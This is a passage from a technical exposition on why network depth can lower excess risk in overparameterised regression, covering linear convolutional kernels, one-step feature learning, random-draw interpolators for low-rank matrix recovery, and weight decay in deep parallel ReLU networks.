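In a fully connected linear network, $\Theta_D$ is a multiple of the identity, so this is the minimum-norm interpolator at every depth. Any other $\Theta_D$ can move the predictor out of the row space. Take again the single training input $(2,1)$ with label $y$ and true coefficients $(0.5,0)$. If $\Theta_D$ gives the second input a weight of $q$ and the first a weight of 1, the interpolator is

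$$\frac{(2,\;q)}{4+q}\,y.$$

At $q=1$ the coefficients are $(0.4,0.2)y$, the minimum-norm interpolator. As $q$ shrinks they approach $(0.5,0)y$, which matches the true coefficients. If the true coefficients had been $(0,1)$, shrinking $q$ would have made the predictions worse.

Depth determines these weights. One example is a network that takes a row of four pixels, with filters of width three, zeros beyond the edges, and a final layer that averages over positions. With no convolutions, the network responds only to the sum of the pixels. Each extra layer eventually multiplies the weight on a pixel's product with itself by 2.62, the weight on products of neighbours by 2.41, and the weights on products of pixels two and three apart by 2 and 1. At these rates, ten layers shrink the weight on neighbours, relative to the weight on a pixel's product with itself, to roughly 44% of its starting value.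 The relative weight shrinks to 7% for pixels two apart and to less than 0.01% for pixels three apart.

In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel does not depend on relations between different pixels. At some intermediate depth, it depends mostly on relations between nearby pixels, which suits images. Nichani and colleagues proved that the bias falls as $\Theta_D$ becomes better aligned with the true coefficients, while the variance is smallest when $\Theta_D$ is the inverse of the input covariance. On images of handwritten digits, the linear model's test loss was lowest at about the depth where $\Theta_D$ was closest to the direction that predicts the labels.

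This gain comes from the architecture, since the training method is the same at every depth. Small architectural details can remove it. In the linear model, if the filters wrap around the edges of the image instead of using zero padding, $\Theta_D$ keeps the same form at every depth and extra layers change nothing.

### One large gradient step

In a fully connected network, depth can lower the excess risk only through training. Bhandarkar and Hanin analyse the simplest case, a single gradient step, in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*. They apply one step of size $\eta$ to a very wide linear network with mean-field scaling, then run ridge regression on the features in hidden layer $\ell$.

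Before the step, the inner products between these features match those of the inputs, so depth has no effect. The step adds a spike to the kernel. If $K_x=XX^\top/d$ is the matrix of inner products between training inputs, the new feature kernel is

$$K_x+\frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;K_x\,yy^\top K_x .$$

The spike stretches the features along $X^\top y$, the direction in which the inputs correlate with the labels. The spike's coefficient in layer $\ell$ is $1^2+2^2+\cdots+\ell^2$, which is 1, 5 and 14 in the first three layers.

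The sum of squares arises because every weight matrix below layer $\ell$ contributes a piece to the change in that layer's features. If the pieces are numbered downwards from layer $\ell$, the $i$-th piece has passed through $i-1$ random matrices and back, which multiplies its average squared size by $i$. Its average overlap with the $j$-th piece is the smaller of $i$ and $j$. For three layers, these overlaps add up to $14 = 1^2 + 2^2 + 3^2$ over all $i$ and $j$.

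If the ridge penalty is zero, the spike has no effect on the predictions. The vector $X^\top y$ is a combination of training inputs, so stretching the features along it does not change the minimum-norm interpolator. With a positive penalty, the new predictor is the ordinary ridge predictor multiplied by a constant $c\ge1$. Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients, but those on high-variance directions least. Multiplying by $c$ can then restore the high-variance coefficients while leaving the others small.

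This helps only if the high-variance directions contain signal. Bhandarkar and Hanin consider inputs with variance $1+\gamma$ in one direction and 1 in all others, true coefficients of length 1, and a share $\rho^2$ of their squared length in the special direction. Writing $\psi=n/d$ and $h=(1+\gamma\psi)/(1-\psi)$, they proved that the step lowers the best achievable excess risk if

$$h^2<\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sigma^2}<h^3 .$$

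For $n/d=0.2$ and $\gamma=10$, $h$ is 3.75 and $\gamma(1+\gamma)$ is 110, so the window for $\rho^2/\sigma^2$ runs from $14.1/110\approx0.13$ to $52.7/110\approx0.48$. Above the lower limit, the signal in the special direction is strong enough that the benefit of the scaling outweighs the harm from amplifying noise. Below the upper limit, a small ridge penalty is useful, which the scaling requires. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gains are also possible outside the window.

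With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho^2=0.25$, which is inside the window, their formulas give these values:

| Predictor | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 3.50 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 1.09 |
| Best ridge regression on the inputs | 1.08 |
| Best ridge regression after one step | 0.93 |

The last row assumes an update strength of 10, where the strength is $\eta^2\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/(6d)$. The best penalty is far larger after the step than before it, and large enough that the predictor points almost in the direction of $X^\top y$.

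If all inputs have equal variance, or if the high-variance direction is orthogonal to the true coefficients, no combination of penalty and step size does better than ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty alone.

The window contains no $\ell$, so depth doesn't affect whether a gain is possible. It only affects the step size needed to get it. With 5,000 inputs, an update strength of 10 requires these steps:

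| Layer $\ell$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike coefficient | 1 | 5 | 14 | 385 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 224 | 100 | 60 | 11 |

Taking a larger step in a shallow network has the same effect as adding layers. The reduction in excess risk therefore comes from combining training with an explicit ridge penalty, and depth amplifies this reduction but isn't needed for it.

### Low-rank targets and randomly drawn weights

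Depth on its own can favour low-rank matrices. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from training by removing gradient descent.

The task is to recover an unknown matrix from $n$ noiseless measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries with known weights. This is linear regression with one coefficient per matrix entry. The model represents the matrix as a product $W_L\cdots W_1$ of hidden width $m$, optionally with activation functions between the factors. Perfect fits differ only in the null space of the measurements, so the researchers measured the error there.

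In their experiments the matrix is $5\times5$ and there are 15 measurements, so ten directions remain undetermined. But if the matrix has rank one, only nine numbers describe it, and 15 measurements are enough. A method biased towards low rank can then find the matrix, while a method without that bias has no basis for choosing among the matrices that fit the measurements.

One study compared gradient descent from small initial weights with Guess and Check, which draws weights at random until a network fits the data. Guess and Check shows the architecture's bias without any bias from the optimiser.

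Extra width hurts the random draw. Alexander and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with no activation function, or with one satisfying $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, the entries of the product behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The part of the matrix that the measurements determine therefore carries no information about the rest, so after fitting the data the draw does no better in the null space than a random matrix. With Gaussian weights, the gap between the draw and a random matrix shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$.

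Extra depth can lower the excess risk of a linear network whose weights are drawn at random and kept only if they fit the measurements. The product of many random square matrices is close to rank one, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and the differences compound. If the target also has rank one, nearly every draw that fits the measurements gives a product close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a fitting draw being far from the target is at most of order $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth. The theorem covers linear networks, a rank-one target of norm 1, measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, and random weights rescaled so that the product has norm 1.

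The experiments match both theorems. With two layers, the random draw got worse as width grew, until it was no better than chance. With width five, it improved as depth rose to ten. Gradient descent did well at all widths and depths with linear and tanh units, but less well with leaky ReLU units. An earlier result explains part of gradient descent's success. With two linear layers and a small enough random initialization, it recovers a low-rank matrix at any width, with a probability that tends to 1 as width grows.

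In this task, the benefit of depth for random draws comes from the architecture, and gradient descent supplies a similar preference even in shallow networks. It is unclear how far this extends. Alexander and colleagues describe earlier experiments on ordinary networks in which depth made both random draws and gradient descent worse, although confounding factors may have affected the results. Their two theorems use different random distributions, and neither allows label noise. A linear network with a single output also does not benefit from a preference for low rank, because its map has rank at most one.

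### A small network inside a large one

A similar argument works for ReLU networks if a small network can represent the true function. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study weights drawn uniformly at random from all those within a fixed range that fit the training labels to a tolerance $\tau$. They call this the "dumbest" optimizer, and their theorems don't apply to arbitrary training methods.

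Suppose a network with width $m_0$ and depth $L_0$ represents the true function to within $\tau/2$, and the trained network has width $m$ and depth $L$. With clean labels, the probability that a random interpolating network is wrong by more than $\tau$ on a new input is, up to logarithms and constants, at most

$$\frac{m_0L_0\,mL}{n}.$$

The proof counts how many large networks contain the small one, as Harel and colleagues do for threshold units. It places the small network in the first $m_0$ units of each layer and gives all the other units biases so negative that they never switch on. The weights leaving these other units can take any value. About $m_0m$ of the $m^2$ weights in each layer are therefore constrained, or about 1% when $m_0=10$ and $m=1{,}000$.

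A random draw contains the small network with probability about $e^{-m_0mL\log Q}$, where $Q$ measures how precisely the constrained weights must be set. A given network that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits all $n$ labels with probability about $e^{-tn}$. Once $tn$ exceeds $m_0mL\log Q$, good networks outnumber networks that bad among those that fit the labels, which gives the bound. The factor $L_0$ comes from $\log Q$, because a generic deep network is more sensitive to small changes in its weights.

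For $m_0=10$, $L_0=3$, $m=1{,}000$ and $L=20$, the product $m_0L_0mL$ is 600,000, while the network has about 20 million weights. The bound can therefore be informative with far fewer examples than weights. It grows linearly with both width and depth, so unnecessary layers increase it only moderately, but it doesn't show that they lower the risk. At a fixed number of examples, the bound becomes uninformative as the width grows, which fits the finding that very wide random draws do no better than chance in matrix factorisation.

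Depth can lower the excess risk if it makes a narrow network able to represent the target. One of Madhow and Wang's examples concerns functions that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network can represent with bounded weights. A network of width $2d+3$ can also represent them to any accuracy if it is deep enough, so depth substitutes for width in this example. At such a fixed small width, and with depth chosen to suit the sample size, the random draw has a squared error of order $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, up to logarithms. This is the best rate for regression with Gaussian noise, though the labels here are noise-free. In five dimensions, the rate is about $n^{-0.62}$.

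The theory also covers the case where an adversary corrupts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels by a bounded amount. The large network has to fit these wrong labels, so the proof adds narrow spikes to the small network. With depth proportional to $n$, the bound on the error probability is then of order $m\epsilon$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the small network. This resembles tempered overfitting, but the factor $m$ makes the bound weak. At width $m = 100$, corrupting 1% of the labels brings the bound to 1, which any probability satisfies. The bound also gets slowly worse as $n$ grows because of a logarithmic factor.

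### Weight decay on deep networks

Approximation theory has long offered a stronger argument for depth. Some functions need enormous width in a shallow network but only a modest size in a deeper one, a gap known as depth separation. Bietti and Bach point out that this doesn't establish that depth helps learning, since many of these constructions have no known efficient training algorithm. Depth separation results of this kind also compare numbers of units, which matter less once networks are overparameterised. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) instead studies networks with unlimited width and a bound on the size of the weights.

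Weight decay is the usual way to limit that size. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, showed how the effect of weight decay depends on depth in a parallel network, which sums the outputs of many separate ReLU subnetworks with $L$ layers each.

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU subnetwork by a positive constant and dividing another by the same constant leaves its output unchanged. To give a subnetwork an overall coefficient $a$, it is cheapest to spread the scale evenly, so that each layer contributes a factor of $|a|^{1/L}$. The sum of squares over the layers is then proportional to

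$$L\,|a|^{2/L}.$$

Weight decay on the layers is therefore an $\ell_p$ penalty on the coefficients, with $p=2/L$. With two layers it is the $\ell_1$ penalty known from two-layer diagonal networks, and with more layers it encourages sparsity more strongly. When $L=2$, one subnetwork with coefficient 1 has the same penalty as a hundred with coefficient 0.01. The penalty on the hundred small ones is 10 times as large as on the single one when $L=4$, and about 40 times as large when $L=10$.

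Such a penalty suits functions that are smooth in most places and change abruptly in a few, because a few well-placed subnetworks can describe the abrupt parts. Kernel ridge regression uses the same smoothness everywhere, so it either blurs the abrupt changes or fits noise in the smooth parts. Zhang and Wang compared the two for one-dimensional functions whose second derivative may jump but has finite total variation. No method that is linear in the labels, including kernel ridge regression, can achieve an error below order $n^{-5/6}$ on all such functions, while the best possible rate for any method is $n^{-6/7}$.

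With the best weight decay, the error of the parallel network is at most of order

$$n^{-6(1-2/L)/(7-2/L)}$$

up to logarithms, plus a constant that shrinks exponentially with $L$. The exponent improves with depth:

| Depth $L$ | 3 | 10 | 62 | 100 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of $1/n$ | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The bound beats the best linear method only beyond 62 layers. Since it is an upper bound, shallower networks may do better than it indicates, and the results in the table depend on the proof as well as on depth. Two-layer networks can also reach the best rate, but they need a non-standard penalty and an activation function matched to the smoothness of the target. The practical advantage of the deep version is that a single architecture adapts to different degrees of smoothness, even within one function, with only the weight decay to tune. The number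 of subnetworks can be arbitrarily large without affecting the bound.

The gain here comes from explicit regularisation, and depth determines which functions the penalty favours. Gradient flow from a small initialisation does not provide the same penalty. In diagonal networks, it leads to the $\ell_1$ solution with two or more layers, whereas weight decay with three or more layers corresponds to an $\ell_p$ penalty with $p < 1$.

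Zhang and Wang also measure the error at the training inputs, where a network that fits every label has an excess risk of exactly $\sigma^2$. These rates are therefore possible only because the penalty stops the network from fitting the noise. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest penalised loss. An $\ell_p$ penalty with $p<1$ is not convex, so gradient descent may settle on a worse solution, which the theorem does not cover.
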